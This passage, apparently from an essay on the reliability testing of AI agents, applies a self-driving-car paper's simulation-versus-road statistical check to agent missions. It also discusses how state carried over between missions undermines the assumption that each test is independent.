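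Most test missions will have to run in a simulation, where E is only an imitation. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check for the same problem with self-driving cars. In its invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The check requires 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points. These results give only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. The check is weak for rare failures, because a small road test will usually show none, and a simulator that also shows none will appear to agree. The two rates can also match even when the failures are entirely different.

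Zhao and colleagues allow a demand to be a scenario, a trip or a mission, provided the statistical assumptions hold at that level, and they leave open which is best. For an agent, the assumptions hold only if each mission starts without traces of the previous one, but saved memories, leftover files and changes to shared data all carry over. People who see an agent succeed will also probably give it harder work, and then even P(start) depends on the agent.

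The assessor can reset the agent between missions only if the real service also does so. Otherwise, each demand has to include everything that carries over from one mission to the next. An agent that looks after one company's servers for a year without a reset would complete only one demand in that time. Since nobody can test thousands of such years, the assessor would have to estimate a failure rate per hour instead, with a model of how one hour affects the next.
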